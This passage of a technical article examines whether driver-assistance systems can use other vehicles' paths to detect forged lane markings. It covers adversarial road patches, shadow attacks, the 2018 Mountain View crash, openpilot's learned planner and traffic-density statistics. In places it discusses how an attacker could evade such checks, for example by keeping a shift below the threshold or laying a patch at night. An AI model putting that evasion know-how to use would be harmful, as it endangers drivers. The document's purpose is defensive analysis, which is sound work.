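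Sato and colleagues also tried replacing the map with the path that a human driver had taken on the same road, and this detected 85% of the attacks. This is close to a test of a traffic cue, although the path came from the recording car's own satellite positions rather than from radar tracking of a vehicle ahead. The result suggests that a human-driven path can be used to detect this kind of forgery about as well as a map can.

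One reason is that the patches caused large errors in the detected lane. The average gap under attack was about 7 m, compared with 0.8 m in the worked example. With a single trail, a 7 m disagreement would be 19 standard deviations, so one vehicle following the real lane may be enough to detect a crude forgery.

An attacker who knows about LaneGuard could keep the difference below its threshold. A steady 0.8 m shift adds only 16 m² to the area LaneGuard measures, about half the average for normal driving, so LaneGuard would almost certainly miss it. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that such an attack would take longer and give the driver time to react, but they did not test this.

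Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.2 would catch the forgery in the worked example with one trail, but it would also cause more false alarms. If a trail check makes one independent comparison every 5 seconds, again with bell-curve errors, false alarms would rise from about 2 an hour to about 20. Real traffic would probably be worse, because lane changes and exits cause large errors more often than a bell curve predicts.

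### When the traffic is wrong

Roadworks are the hardest case because either the painted lines or the traffic can be right. A lead driver may miss clear temporary lines. But where workers have left the old lines beside the new ones, drivers may be following the correct lane while the camera detects the wrong one.

On snow, drivers tend to follow the ruts left by earlier vehicles, and the ruts may cut across the lanes beneath. Because the errors of vehicles in the same ruts have a correlation near 1, ten of them provide about as much evidence of the lane as one, and the disagreement in the worked example would stay at 2.2. Following the ruts may still be sensible, because they often have better grip and other drivers will expect it. These are reasons to accept the path as drivable, but they don't prove where the lane is.

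The most serious problem is a common-mode failure, in which the lead vehicle's software misreads the same marking. The disagreement between markings and traffic then falls to zero, and a weighted average of the two gives the wrong lane higher confidence than the markings alone would.

Even one such vehicle among several can make the check fail. Suppose that one of the four independent trails in the worked example follows the forged line the full 0.8 m. The average trail then moves 0.2 m toward the line, and the disagreement drops from 4.0 to just under 3. The alarm does not sound, although three of the four drivers ignored the marking.

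A single fault can also affect both the lines and the bearings to other vehicles if one camera supplies them. Low sun can degrade both, and a camera mounted at a slight angle shifts both in the same direction. The 2023 patent application suggests separate sensors for this reason, such as a camera for markings and lidar for vehicles. Radar would also work for vehicles.

Sato and colleagues object that added sensors may give attackers a new way in, and the objection is fair for any cross-check. When the cross-check uses traffic, an attacker could mislead the system by driving one or more of the vehicles it tracks.

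### Conditions for an override

Overriding a painted line should require more evidence than raising an alarm, because the car will act against a line it detects. Three conditions seem necessary, and each addresses one of the failures above.

Several independent vehicles should agree on the path. A convoy driving in the same ruts, or a queue of cars whose software copies the car in front, should count as roughly one vehicle. The ego vehicle usually can't tell what software another car is running, but it can look for small differences in when and how each vehicle turns. Similar paths don't prove that the cars are copying each other, because careful drivers might also take similar paths.

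Other vehicles' trails must pass through the disputed stretch, where the painted lines and the traffic separate, to count as evidence. Four vehicles that have not yet reached a bend in forged lane markings provide no evidence about it, however steadily they have driven so far. A trail that ends at the start of the bend because the vehicle has gone out of view provides none either.

The path must also be physically possible for the ego vehicle. It has to stay inside the road edges and clear of obstacles, and its bends must be gentle enough for the speed. At 20 m/s, a limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration rules out any bend with a radius below about 130 m. The same tests apply to the painted lane. If the painted line leads into a barrier and the traffic does not, the case for overriding the line is much stronger than it would be based on the vehicle trails alone.

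The worked example shows why one vehicle's trail should not be enough to override the painted lines. With a single trail, the system raises an alarm only when the disagreement is at least 1.09 m, so an override would move the car at least that far from the painted center. If the line was genuine, that move would take a RAV4 over the edge of its highway lane. With four independent trails, the smallest such move is 0.60 m, which leaves the car just inside the lane.

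### Warning, slowing or steering

Warning the driver is the mildest response, and a false warning does little direct harm. But the warning comes at most one headway before the ego vehicle reaches the disputed stretch. In the Dirty Road Patch study, the car then took about 0.9 seconds to reach the lane edge. The driver therefore has at most 2.9 seconds with a 2-second headway, barely more than the 2.5 seconds the study allowed for a reaction, and at most 1.8 seconds with a 0.9-second headway.

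Slowing down gives the system more time and reduces the drift. Braking at 2 m/s² for 2 seconds takes a car from 20 m/s to 16 m/s. Because the sideways error from a false curvature grows with the square of the speed, the car then drifts 36% less in the same time. Gentle braking is also easy to undo if the alarm is false, although frequent unexplained braking would annoy drivers and could surprise the driver behind.

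An override acts immediately and needs no action from the driver, so it is the only one of the three responses that is fast enough at short headways. It is also the only one that can steer a car out of a correctly marked lane.

Engineers could limit the effect of a wrong source by letting the painted line shift the car at most a set distance, say 0.4 m, from the trails of other vehicles. In the worked example, whichever source was wrong, the car would end up 0.4 m off center and a RAV4 would remain in a highway lane. This works only for small disagreements, because when one path goes left of a barrier and the other goes right, a path between them leads into the barrier.

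The system could reasonably warn the driver and slow down gently at the first alarm, and override only if the three conditions hold and the driver has not responded. For now, this order rests on a judgment about the downsides of each response, because the studies described here did not compare the three responses against forged markings in traffic.

### The Mountain View crash

A fatal crash shows how real lane markings can mislead a car while another vehicle is in front of it. On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot was traveling south on US-101 in Mountain View, California, when it steered into the gore, the paved area between the main lanes and an exit ramp, and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* that the probable cause was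 Autopilot steering into the gore because of system limitations, together with a distracted driver who relied on it too much.

That summary does not mention a lead vehicle, but accounts of the board's findings do. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020) reports, from the car's data, that the Tesla was following about 83 feet (25 m) behind another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph between 10 and 6 seconds before impact. At 5.9 seconds, the Tesla began to steer left. At 3.9 seconds, its cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead, and the car accelerated from 61.9 mph toward its set speed of 75 mph.

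Wagman (2020) reports in *Tesla crash* that the lane detector tracked both lane lines until about 5 seconds before impact, then lost them and began to follow lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before impact, with the car nearly centered in the gore, it picked up a right-hand line with high confidence. The gore had a wide painted line on each side, and the system was treating these as the edges of a lane.

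So for about 2 seconds after the car began to steer left, it still detected the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle stayed in its lane, a consistency check could have found a large disagreement between its path and the painted lines. The center of the gore is more than half a lane width from the center of the lane beside it, or over 1.8 m for a standard US highway lane. With the errors from the worked example, the disagreement would be about 5 standard deviations, even with a single trail.

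Neither account reports where the lead vehicle went. The Tesla may have lost track of it by turning out from behind it, which would fit the timing, or the other driver may have changed lanes. It is also unclear whether Autopilot stored a trail. If it did, and the gap was still 25 m, the Tesla would have reached the end of the trail within a second of losing the vehicle.

The lead vehicle may have contributed to the error, perhaps by hiding some of the paint. NTSB staff could not determine exactly why the car steered left, but Wagman, citing the Associated Press, reports that they suspected a combination of faded lines, bright sun and the vehicle ahead.

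The road layout was a problem in other cases too. IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018) reports that the institute's own test drives suggested lane markings and seams could confuse Autopilot where a highway splits. It also describes a similar crash in Hayward, California, in September 2017, in which the driver was unhurt.

A warning might have helped at Mountain View. An alarm as late as 3.9 seconds before impact would have left more than the 2.5 seconds usually allowed for a reaction, though a driver absorbed in a phone game could well need longer. If the car had not sped up, it would have hit the barrier at 61.9 mph instead of 70.8 mph, with about 24% less energy. A system that loses track of the vehicle ahead just as the lane lines jump sideways has good reason to hold its speed, but an ordinary cruise control treats the road as clear.

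Tesla changed its software afterward. Wagman lists better recognition of faded markings, and faster alerts when the driver's hands are off the wheel and the system either detects an unusual lane line or finds neither a valid line nor a lead vehicle. Tesla also added a warning with hard braking when the car nears the end of the space it can drive in. None of the listed changes makes the car follow traffic instead of a line that it detects.

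## Traffic cues inside learned path planners

Engineers train a learned path planner on recordings of human driving, adjusting the network until its path is close to the one the driver took. The network has no written rule for choosing between painted lines and traffic. If the positions of other vehicles help to predict the driver's path, the network can come to rely on them without anyone planning it.

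openpilot is a useful example because Comma.ai publishes the code and has described its training methods in detail. Early versions steered mainly by detected lane lines. Later versions still detect the lines but no longer use them for steering.

### How a network can learn to follow traffic

In most recordings with a lead vehicle, both drivers keep to the same lane. The lead vehicle's position therefore predicts where the driver behind will go, even though the lane explains both paths. Training strengthens any connection that reduces prediction error, whether it responds to the lane itself or to something that usually accompanies it.

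A network trained to minimize squared error should learn to approximate a weighted average of the two cues, lane lines and traffic. With the errors from the earlier worked example, clear lines would get 92% of the weight and one lead vehicle 8%. If worn paint raised the error of the lines from 0.1 m to 0.7 m, the vehicle would get 80%. A network that responds to the condition of the paint could therefore learn something like a fallback rule that shifts gradually from lines to traffic.

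An anecdote from Comma.ai's early days suggests that networks do pick up cues in this way. In *Imitation Learning*, the company's founder, geohot (2023), recalls a first network that was trained only to predict the steering angle from a camera image. It drove badly, but it had some tendency to avoid crossing lane lines.

Overriding a clear line is harder to learn, because the training data must include clear lines that were wrong. Suppose that a fraction ε of clear lines are false, by any amount up to 3 m to either side. If the lines and the lead vehicle disagree by a distance d, the odds that the line is false are roughly

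odds = (ε/6) ÷ [e^(−d²/2s²) / (s√(2π))]

where s is the combined error of the two cues, here 0.36 m. If one clear line in 10,000 is false, a disagreement of 0.8 m gives odds of only about 1 in 6,000. The odds reach even at a disagreement of 1.7 m. If one line in 100 is false, they reach even at 1.3 m.

So even an ideal network trained on ordinary driving would follow the forged line in the worked example. It would follow the other vehicles instead only if their paths differed much more from the line. A real network might not do so even then, because rare cases have little effect on training.

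Roadworks could provide some of the missing examples, because where old lines remain beside new ones, the recorded driver may have followed the traffic and ignored some clearly visible markings. Recordings in which the lead vehicle takes an exit and the driver behind stays on the highway train the network not to follow the lead vehicle. How much a lead vehicle influences the network's path probably depends on what else is in the image.

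Imitation learning can also teach a network to ignore misleading marks without using other vehicles as a cue. In the recorded drives, drivers constantly pass over tar seams, tire marks and road patches without changing course. A learned planner that is not misled by a forged marking while following another car may therefore be using that car's path, or it may have learned that drivers ignore such marks.

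### Why the weighting is hard to measure

In a weighted average, an engineer can look up how much the lead vehicle counts. In the worked example it is 8%, so moving the vehicle 0.5 m to the left moves the planned path 0.04 m to the left. The equivalent quantity for a network is a sensitivity:

s_lead = change in planned path ÷ change in lead vehicle's position

A learned path planner does not store its sensitivity to the lead vehicle as a single number. The lead vehicle enters the network as a group of pixels, and its effect passes through many layers that also process the road, the lines and the surroundings. Measuring the sensitivity in one scene reveals little about others, because it could be 0.8 on snow, 0.05 beside fresh paint and close to zero when the lead vehicle's turn signal is flashing.

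A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. If it highlights the lead vehicle, it still doesn't show whether the network uses that vehicle as evidence of the lane or as an obstacle to avoid. A lead vehicle used as lane evidence pulls the planned path toward its own, while a parked car at the roadside pushes the path away. Comma.ai's release posts *openpilot 0.10* and *openpilot 0.11* both mention better reactions around parked cars, so other vehicles clearly affect the planner's driving, but this isn't evidence that the planner uses them to find the lane.

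Editing the lead vehicle out of the image is a more direct test, but it also reveals the road it was hiding. If the planned path changes, the newly visible paint could be the reason. Moving the vehicle slightly sideways is a cleaner test, provided the edit doesn't hide or expose a lane line.

Altering training images can mislead a path planner, as Comma.ai found with its own network. To teach the network to return to the lane after drifting, the company altered recorded images to look as if the car had moved sideways. The correct answer was always the human driver's path. The alteration left small distortions that grew with the distance from that path, and the network learned to measure them instead of detecting the lane. Images from a real road had no such distortions, so the network always behaved as if the car were already in the right place.

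*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), Comma.ai's paper on its newer training method, calls this cheating or shortcut learning. It is direct evidence that a driving network can rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Following the lead vehicle could be another shortcut, though a much more useful one, because lead vehicles also exist on real roads.

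### openpilot's early mix of lines and predicted path

The steering-angle network that geohot describes could drive for perhaps 10 seconds before small errors built up and the car drifted to one side. Comma.ai fixed this with another network that estimated the positions of the left and right lane lines. In the first version of openpilot, the steering command was basically

steering = f_steer(image) − α × mean[f_lane(image)]

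The mean of the two line positions is zero when the car is halfway between the detected lines, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the steering network doesn't itself steer toward any particular position in the lane, the car settles only at that midpoint. A forged marking that moves both detected lines 0.8 m to the right then moves the car 0.8 m to the right. A smaller α slows the drift but doesn't change where the car ends up.

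Later versions combined the lane lines with a predicted path, the network's estimate of where a human would drive. *WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper by Liang, Jiao and colleagues, analyzes the planner's code and describes its output as a weighted sum of the left line, the right line and the predicted path. The weights come from the network's confidence in each line. The car steers close to the middle of the two lines when confidence is high and relies more on the predicted path when it is low.

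Any traffic cue that the network had learned could affect steering through the predicted path, so its influence depended on how much weight was left over from the lines. One natural rule is to give the lines a weight equal to the probability that at least one of them is real. If the two confidence scores p_left and p_right are independent probabilities, this is

w = p_left + p_right − p_left·p_right

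The predicted path has the remaining weight, 1 − w. The table shows the results of this rule when a forged marking shifts both lines by 0.8 m. It compares a predicted path that stays in the true lane, perhaps because of a lead vehicle, with one that the marking bends by 0.6 m.

| Confidence in each line | Weight of the lines | Steering error if predicted path is correct | Steering error if predicted path is off by 0.6 m |
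|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.79 m | 0.80 m |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.67 m | 0.77 m |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.41 m | 0.70 m |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.15 m | 0.64 m |

When the network's confidence in each lane line is 0.9, even a perfect predicted path reduces the error by less than 1 cm. At a confidence of 0.3, a perfect path roughly halves the error and would keep a RAV4 inside a highway lane. Under this rule, traffic could therefore help only if the forged marking also lowered the network's confidence in the lines.

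Liang and colleagues placed the patch from the Dirty Road Patch study 40 m along a simulated road. Confidence in both lane lines fell sharply when the car was at about 30 m, before it had started to drift. Weight therefore shifted from the lines to the predicted path, as the designers intended. But the patch had bent both the detected lines and the predicted path toward the same side, and the car still went more than 1 m off course.

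This is another common-mode failure. The same network produced the lines and the predicted path from the same images, so they were not independent estimates. Liang and colleagues did not vary the traffic, so their results do not show whether a lead vehicle would have kept the predicted path straighter.

The predicted lane lines and path could also be wrong together without an attack. In October 2020, users complained that openpilot was crossing the inner lane line in long bends at night. Comma.ai traced the fault to the software that had reconstructed the car's movement in the training recordings. Headlights shining on long continuous lines had caused errors in the reconstruction, so the training data placed both the human path and the lane lines too far toward the inside of the bend. The network learned both errors, so comparing its two outputs would not have revealed the fault.

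A year earlier, some cars had left their lanes on clearly marked roads in bright daylight. The network was detecting a line down the middle of the lane because its training data included sunlight reflected from the car's hood, mislabeled as lane paint. Lane lines dominated the steering at the time, so one confident false detection was enough to move the car. Comma.ai corrected the labels and retrained the network.

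### A defense based on uncertainty

The drop in confidence near the patch suggested a way to detect the attack. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents a defense that starts when openpilot's overall confidence falls below a threshold.

The defense first estimates how uncertain each point on the detected lines is. The network already outputs one estimate, for noise in the data. To get another, the software runs the network 20 times on the same image, each time switching off a random 20% of certain connections. If the answers vary widely, the network is probably dealing with something unlike its training data. The total uncertainty is

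σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model

The software then moves each detected line toward the middle of the lane by one σ_total. A left line detected at 1.8 m with an uncertainty of 0.3 m, for example, moves in to 1.5 m. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two adjusted lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a roughly triangular area. The planner calculates a new path from these lines, giving the less certain line less weight, and blends it with openpilot's original path:

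path = (1 − c) × new path + c × original path

where c is the overall confidence. At a confidence of 0.2, the new path gets 80% of the weight.

The defense also stores the last seven network outputs, which cover 0.35 seconds, and uses the most confident one when confidence drops. At 20 m/s the car travels 7 m in that time, so a slightly older output is still useful. Finally, the car brakes.

Jiao and colleagues tested the defense in a driving simulator at 20 m/s, with patches at three distances and with different shares of the patch altered. The original openpilot went 0.8 to 1.2 m off course. The defense reduced the lateral deviation by 55% to 91%, to between 0.1 and 0.4 m. A RAV4 would stay within a highway lane at these deviations, but at 0.4 m it would cross the lane edge on the narrower local road.

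Another test used recorded images from a straight four-lane highway. The original system went more than 1.5 m off course, and the defense reduced this deviation by about 67%. The car's speed was fixed, so braking cannot explain the improvement.

This evidence also does not show that traffic cues made the defense work. The defense has no step that uses another vehicle's position, and Jiao and colleagues did not compare runs with and without a lead vehicle. The defense reduces the influence of uncertain lines and reuses images from before the confidence dropped, which is enough to explain the result.

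The defense's main weakness is that it starts only when the network's confidence drops. The dirty-looking patch lowers that confidence, but a clean, freshly painted false line might not. An attacker could also design a patch to keep confidence high, which Jiao and colleagues did not test. A comparison with traffic would be most valuable in these cases, because it doesn't depend on the false line looking suspicious.

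### Removing lane lines from the planner

Comma.ai regarded lane lines as a temporary aid. Schäfer (2024), the company's head of autonomy, writes in *Autonomy* that openpilot had always predicted the path a human would drive, but for years used it only where lane lines were unclear. In March 2021 the company released an optional network that could steer well by the predicted path alone, and in July 2022 it made this the default.

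Outside researchers describe the same design in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022). They rebuilt from scratch the part of openpilot that predicts the car's trajectory directly from camera images. They concluded that it worked in many simple driving situations.

A network trained to copy human drivers does not learn to recover from small errors. A human driver who is 10 cm from the middle of a straight lane will most likely keep driving straight. A network that copies this never returns to the middle, and further errors push it farther away. Comma.ai therefore trains its planner in a simulator, where the network's steering determines its next input and the target path always leads back toward the human path.

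Goff and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing three versions of the planner. They trained one on recordings alone, one in a simulator that shifts the viewpoint of recorded images, and one in a world model, which is a neural network that generates new video in response to the car's movements.

| Training method | Lane-centering tests passed | Lane-change tests passed | Average path error on recorded driving |
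|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings alone | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Shifted recorded images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The version with the smallest error on recorded driving was by far the worst at staying in its lane. So if editing a vehicle in a recorded image changes the predicted path, where the car goes may not change by a similar amount.

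### What the newer planner can get from a lead vehicle

The planner that Goff and colleagues describe has two neural networks. The larger one turns each image into a compact set of features and learns to predict lane lines, road edges, information about the lead vehicle and the car's future path. The smaller one takes the features from the last 2 seconds and outputs the steering and acceleration. openpilot shows the predicted lane lines and road edges to the driver but never uses them to steer.

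The steering network still receives the features the other network uses to predict the lines and the lead vehicle, so it has information about both. This doesn't prove that it uses the information about the vehicle.

To discourage shortcuts, Comma.ai limited the features to roughly 700 bits of information by adding random noise during training. The capacity of one feature is

½ log₂(1 + signal power/noise power)

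so a feature with a signal three times as strong as the noise carries one bit. Even 700 bits leave plenty of room for a traffic cue. Recording a vehicle's sideways position to the nearest 10 cm, within a range of 4 m, takes only about 5 bits.

At a headway of 2 seconds or less, the 2-second memory covers the lead vehicle's movement over the whole stretch of road between the two cars, so the network could learn something similar to trail following without explicitly storing a trail. At a headway of 3 seconds, the memory no longer includes the moment when the lead vehicle was on the road just in front of the ego vehicle.

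Training in a simulator may encourage a path planner to use lead vehicles. When the simulator shifts the viewpoint 0.5 m sideways, a vehicle 30 m ahead appears to move by about 1°, but the planner must still predict the human driver's path. The lead vehicle's position in the image therefore helps show how far the car has strayed from that path. Clear lane lines show this more precisely, so the lead vehicle should matter most where the lines are poor. This follows from the training method, but Goff and colleagues did not measure it.

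### Why a planner without lane lines can still follow false ones

Lane markings still influence a learned planner even when it no longer uses detected lines. Human drivers stay between the lines, so the markings are among the best predictors of the path that the network learns to copy.

In the shadow experiment, a 2022 Honda Civic running openpilot v0.9.5 mistook two stripes of sunlight for lane lines and steered between them, even though Comma.ai had already removed lane lines from the default steering. According to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*, the 0.9 series dates from between 2022 and 2025 and steers by a trajectory from the network.

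The false lines on the display could not have steered the car in the default mode. The stripes probably affected both the displayed lines and the planned path through the same image features. Although the test lane was unusually narrow, the result shows that a forged marking can still be dangerous after engineers stop using lane lines explicitly.

The newer design may have one advantage over the old mix. The old rule limited how much the predicted path could contribute when confidence in the lines was high. Without that rule, a lead vehicle could in principle influence the steering even when the paint is clear, depending on what the network has learned.

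The network also outputs five candidate paths. If a forged line bends right while the traffic goes straight, one candidate might follow the line and another the traffic. Software could treat a wide gap between them as a warning. But candidates can also differ where the driver might reasonably go either way, as at an exit, and all five could follow the false line. The 2025 design outputs a single steering command separately from the candidates, so a safer candidate would not by itself change where the car goes.

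### Training in generated traffic

The 2025 and 2026 versions of openpilot changed the source of the training examples. Version 0.10, which kvynlim dates to August 2025, used a world model to calculate the path the planner should learn. Before that, Comma.ai used a hand-tuned controller to turn the human path into steering targets. The training images still came from shifted recordings.

In version 0.11, released in 2026, the world model generates the images too. Comma.ai trained this model on 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving video. It receives 2 seconds of past video and 1 second of future video, and fills in up to 7 seconds between them. Because the model receives future video, it can compute a path that ends where the human driver ended up. The planner has to learn the same behavior without the future video.

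In shifted recordings, a neighboring vehicle doesn't react if the simulated car swerves toward it. A world model can generate a reaction, which should make the training more realistic, but it can also get the other vehicles' motion wrong. If a generated lead vehicle drifted sideways whenever the ego vehicle did, the planner would learn that lead vehicles are poor evidence of the lane.

Goff and colleagues checked part of the simulation by commanding a sideways movement of 0.5 m and measuring the movement in the generated video. The model reproduced the movement, but not fully. They also found that compressing the images barely affected how accurately another network located lane lines, as its average error rose from 0.159 m to 0.160 m. They gave no equivalent figure for the position of a lead vehicle, which one would want before relying on this training to teach a traffic cue.

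The driving tests included 24 lane-centering scenarios on straights and turns, with small offsets in the car's starting position, and 20 lane-change scenarios that also varied the starting offset. In the road trial, 500 users drove with the two simulator-trained versions of openpilot for about two months. The system was active for 48% of the distance with one version and 52% with the other. These figures suggest that drivers found the steering usable, but they do not separate the influence of lane lines from that of other cars.

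Comma.ai has tested the use of lead vehicles more directly for speed control. For version 0.10, it ran 25 simulated approaches to a stopped vehicle and measured how confidently the network detected that vehicle. The default speed control in that version still used an explicit rule for the vehicle ahead, but its steering did not. Version 0.11 keeps what Comma.ai calls a lead-car fallback and otherwise uses the detection outputs only for display.

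Detection of stopped vehicles has since become a separate safety issue. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the US regulator opened an investigation in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. Opening an investigation does not mean the regulator has found the software at fault. The crashes also raise a different question from how to find the lane, since a car can accurately follow the path of moving traffic and still fail to brake for a stopped vehicle.

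## Empty roads and missing traffic

A car can use other vehicles to find its lane only when there are vehicles to track. Lundquist and Schön could track at least one vehicle for only about half of their 78-minute drive. They counted vehicles in any lane, so there was probably a vehicle in the car's own lane less often.

### How often there is a vehicle ahead

The chance of having a lead vehicle depends mainly on how much traffic the lane carries. TU Delft's *Microscopic flow characteristics*, a textbook chapter, starts from the assumption that drivers behave independently, so that vehicles pass any point at random. If q vehicles per second use the lane, an average of qh pass in h seconds, and the chance that none passes is e^(−qh). The chance of a vehicle within h seconds ahead is therefore

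P = 1 − e^(−qh)

With 300 vehicles an hour, for example, q is 0.083 per second. Over 3 seconds qh is 0.25, which gives a chance of 22%.

Three seconds is a generous limit for a usable trail. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it corresponds to 90 m, and at that distance the 0.3° bearing error assumed earlier already shifts a point sideways by 0.47 m.

The table also shows how often a car would have at least 5 seconds of clear road and, on a highway with three lanes in its direction, how often it would have at least four vehicles within 5 seconds. Four matches the number of independent trails that exposed the forged marking in the earlier worked example.

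| Vehicles per lane per hour | Vehicle within 3 s in the same lane | At least 5 s of clear road in the lane | Four or more vehicles within 5 s, three lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 92% | about 0.01% |
| 300 | 22% | 66% | 4% |
| 1,200 | 63% | 19% | 73% |

A single lead vehicle is fairly common in moderate traffic, but a group large enough to justify an override is rare until the road is busy.

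Official traffic counts show which of these rows is typical. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Weighted Average Daily Traffic per Lane* (2025) reports that Ohio's urban principal arterials (main city roads other than freeways) carried 4,693 vehicles per lane per day in 2024. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Hourly Percent By Vehicle Type* gives each hour's share of weekday traffic on such roads, based on counts from 2021. Together they give a rough estimate of how traffic in one lane varies over a day.

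| Hour | Share of the day's traffic | Vehicles in the lane | Vehicle within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 am | 0.2% | 9 | 0.8% |
| 5–6 am | 2.1% | 98 | 8% |
| 7–8 am | 6.4% | 300 | 22% |
| 4–5 pm | 8.6% | 406 | 29% |
| 11 pm–midnight | 0.8% | 39 | 3% |

Most people drive during the busy hours. If each hour is weighted by its traffic, the average driver on this road would have a vehicle within 3 seconds about 21% of the time. Urban interstates are much busier, with a US average of 12,520 vehicles per lane per day. If 8.6% of those vehicles also pass between 4 and 5 pm, the chance of having one within 3 seconds during that hour is 59%.

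### Where the formula fails

Random arrivals describe light traffic well when there is plenty of room to overtake. Elsewhere, vehicles bunch up behind slower ones, and traffic lights release them in groups. TU Delft's chapter compares the formula with headways measured on a two-lane road carrying 639 vehicles an hour in one lane. The formula fits poorly because it predicts too many extremely short headways, which drivers avoid.

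*Models of Single Lane Time Headway Distributions* treats traffic as a mixture of vehicles that are following another and vehicles that are not. This model fitted measurements from the M4 motorway in England and two-way roads in Indiana better than the alternatives tested. In some lanes, followers' headways averaged only 1.3 to 1.6 seconds.

Bunching makes lead vehicles more common than the formula predicts. If half the vehicles in a lane carrying 300 an hour were following at about 1.5 seconds, at least half would have a lead vehicle within 3 seconds, rather than the 22% from the formula. Traffic lights bunch vehicles on Ohio's arterials, so the daytime figures for those roads are probably too low. But the first vehicle in each group still has an empty road ahead, and it would reach a forged marking before the others.

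Engineers could use measurements instead of the formula. In *Approximated Headway Distributions of Free-Flowing Traffic on Ohio Freeways*, Zwahlen, Oner and Suravaram recorded headways at six freeway sites over three days and related them to traffic volume. Engineers can use the results to convert an hourly traffic count directly into a headway distribution for each lane.

Drivers also choose when to switch assistance on. *Evaluation of the Intelligent Cruise Control System* (Koziol, Inman and colleagues, 1999) analyzed a Michigan trial in which 108 people drove cars that kept a set headway automatically. They drove with cruise control mostly in light or moderate traffic. If people use lane centering the same way, they use it most when lead vehicles are scarce. That may be less true today, because the Michigan system worked only above 40 km/h and many current systems also work in traffic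 jams.

When the Michigan drivers had a vehicle ahead on a freeway, it was usually close enough to provide a trail. US DOT's *Evaluation of Intelligent Cruise Control System* (2001), a summary of the same trial, gives an average headway of 1.9 seconds with the system on. Per 100 km of freeway, other vehicles cut in 12 times and the drivers changed lanes 8 times. If each of these events leaves the car without a clean trail for 7 seconds, roughly the time for one lane change plus one headway, the loss at the average speed of 106 km/h is about 4% of the distance, much less than the loss from empty road.

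### Forged markings on quiet roads

An attacker needs no special effort to avoid traffic cues. The Dirty Road Patch study targeted free-flow driving, which Sato and colleagues describe as the most common situation for lane centering. Its condition of 5 to 9 seconds of clear road corresponds to 150 to 270 m at 30 m/s. At 150 m, the same bearing error shifts a trail by 0.79 m, more than the clearance on each side of a RAV4 in a highway lane.

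The researchers hand-picked the 40 driving clips from more than 33 hours of recordings, choosing free-flow periods because they were convenient for inserting the patch. The high success rates therefore apply to a car with open road ahead, not to one in a queue.

Sato and colleagues also assumed that an attacker would lay the patch when the road was emptiest, such as late at night. On the Ohio arterial, one vehicle passes in each lane about every six minutes between 2 and 3 am, so a car that reaches the patch soon after it is laid will almost certainly be alone. But the patch stays on the road, and by 8 am more than a fifth of the cars that reach it should have a lead vehicle close enough to help. Traffic cues could therefore protect some later cars but not the first.

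The shadow attack needs sunlight, so cars would meet the false lines in daytime, when more of them have a vehicle ahead. Even then, most cars on a road with 300 vehicles per lane per hour would be driving in free flow. According to *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, an attacker can cast the lines from private property, without placing anything on the road.

### Dense traffic hides the road

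In dense traffic the situation should reverse, because the vehicle ahead provides a strong cue to the lane and hides much of the road. This expectation is based on geometry rather than a test.

A camera behind the windshield usually sits lower than the roof of the vehicle ahead, so it can't see over it. In the middle of the lane, the visible road ends at that vehicle's rear bumper. The lines at the lane's edges remain visible somewhat farther. For a gap g, a lane of width L and a lead vehicle of width w, both centered, they disappear from view at a distance of

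g × L/w

In a lane 3.6 m wide, a vehicle ahead that is 1.8 m wide hides the lane markings beyond twice the gap between it and the camera. A wider vehicle, such as a truck, hides markings that are closer to the camera.

At 106 km/h with a headway of 1.9 seconds, the gap is about 51 m after subtracting 5 m for the lead vehicle's length. The patches in the main Dirty Road Patch experiment were 24 to 36 m long, so the camera could still see a whole patch for a moment. In a jam at 5 m/s with a 2-second headway, the gap is only 5 m. The camera would see just a small part of the patch at a time, and the car would drift much less for the same error in curvature.

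The lead vehicle has already driven over any part of the lane that comes into view behind it. Its trail therefore passes through the disputed stretch before the camera sees the marking there, which meets one of the conditions for an override. On an open road, the camera may see the marking long before any tracked vehicle reaches it.

A marking can still do harm when the camera sees it late. In the Dirty Road Patch experiment, the patch worked even though it began only 7 m in front of the car in the first image. A lead vehicle would change how much of the patch beyond those 7 m the camera could see. The simulations by Chen and colleagues cannot show how much that matters, because the simulated attack altered the network's output directly, whether or not the lead vehicle hid the patch.

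### Stored paths from earlier drives

When the road is empty, the main remedy is to use the paths of vehicles that passed earlier. Software learns the course of the lane from many previous drives and saves it in a map as a stored path. This path can provide a second estimate of the lane when there is no traffic, such as at 3 am.

The best-known example comes from Mobileye, which supplies cameras and chips for driver assistance. Its paper *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* explains how customers' cars gather the data. Their cameras identify lane markings, curbs, signs and poles, and software reduces these to about 10 kilobytes per kilometer. At 100 km/h that is about 1 megabyte an hour, which is little enough to send over a mobile connection. Mobileye's servers combine the uploads into a map that the company calls the Roadbook.

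The map also describes how people drive. Mobileye's *AV Maps vs HD Maps* lists the usual traffic speed on each stretch of road, along with curbs and lane markers. Mobileye writes that if darkness, rain or snow hides the lines, a connected car can use the stored lines and the pattern of past traffic to warn a drifting driver or steer back into the lane. CarSifu's *This new lane assistant doesn't even need road markings to work* reports plans to give Volkswagen's electric cars such a system, which would follow the path earlier vehicles took.

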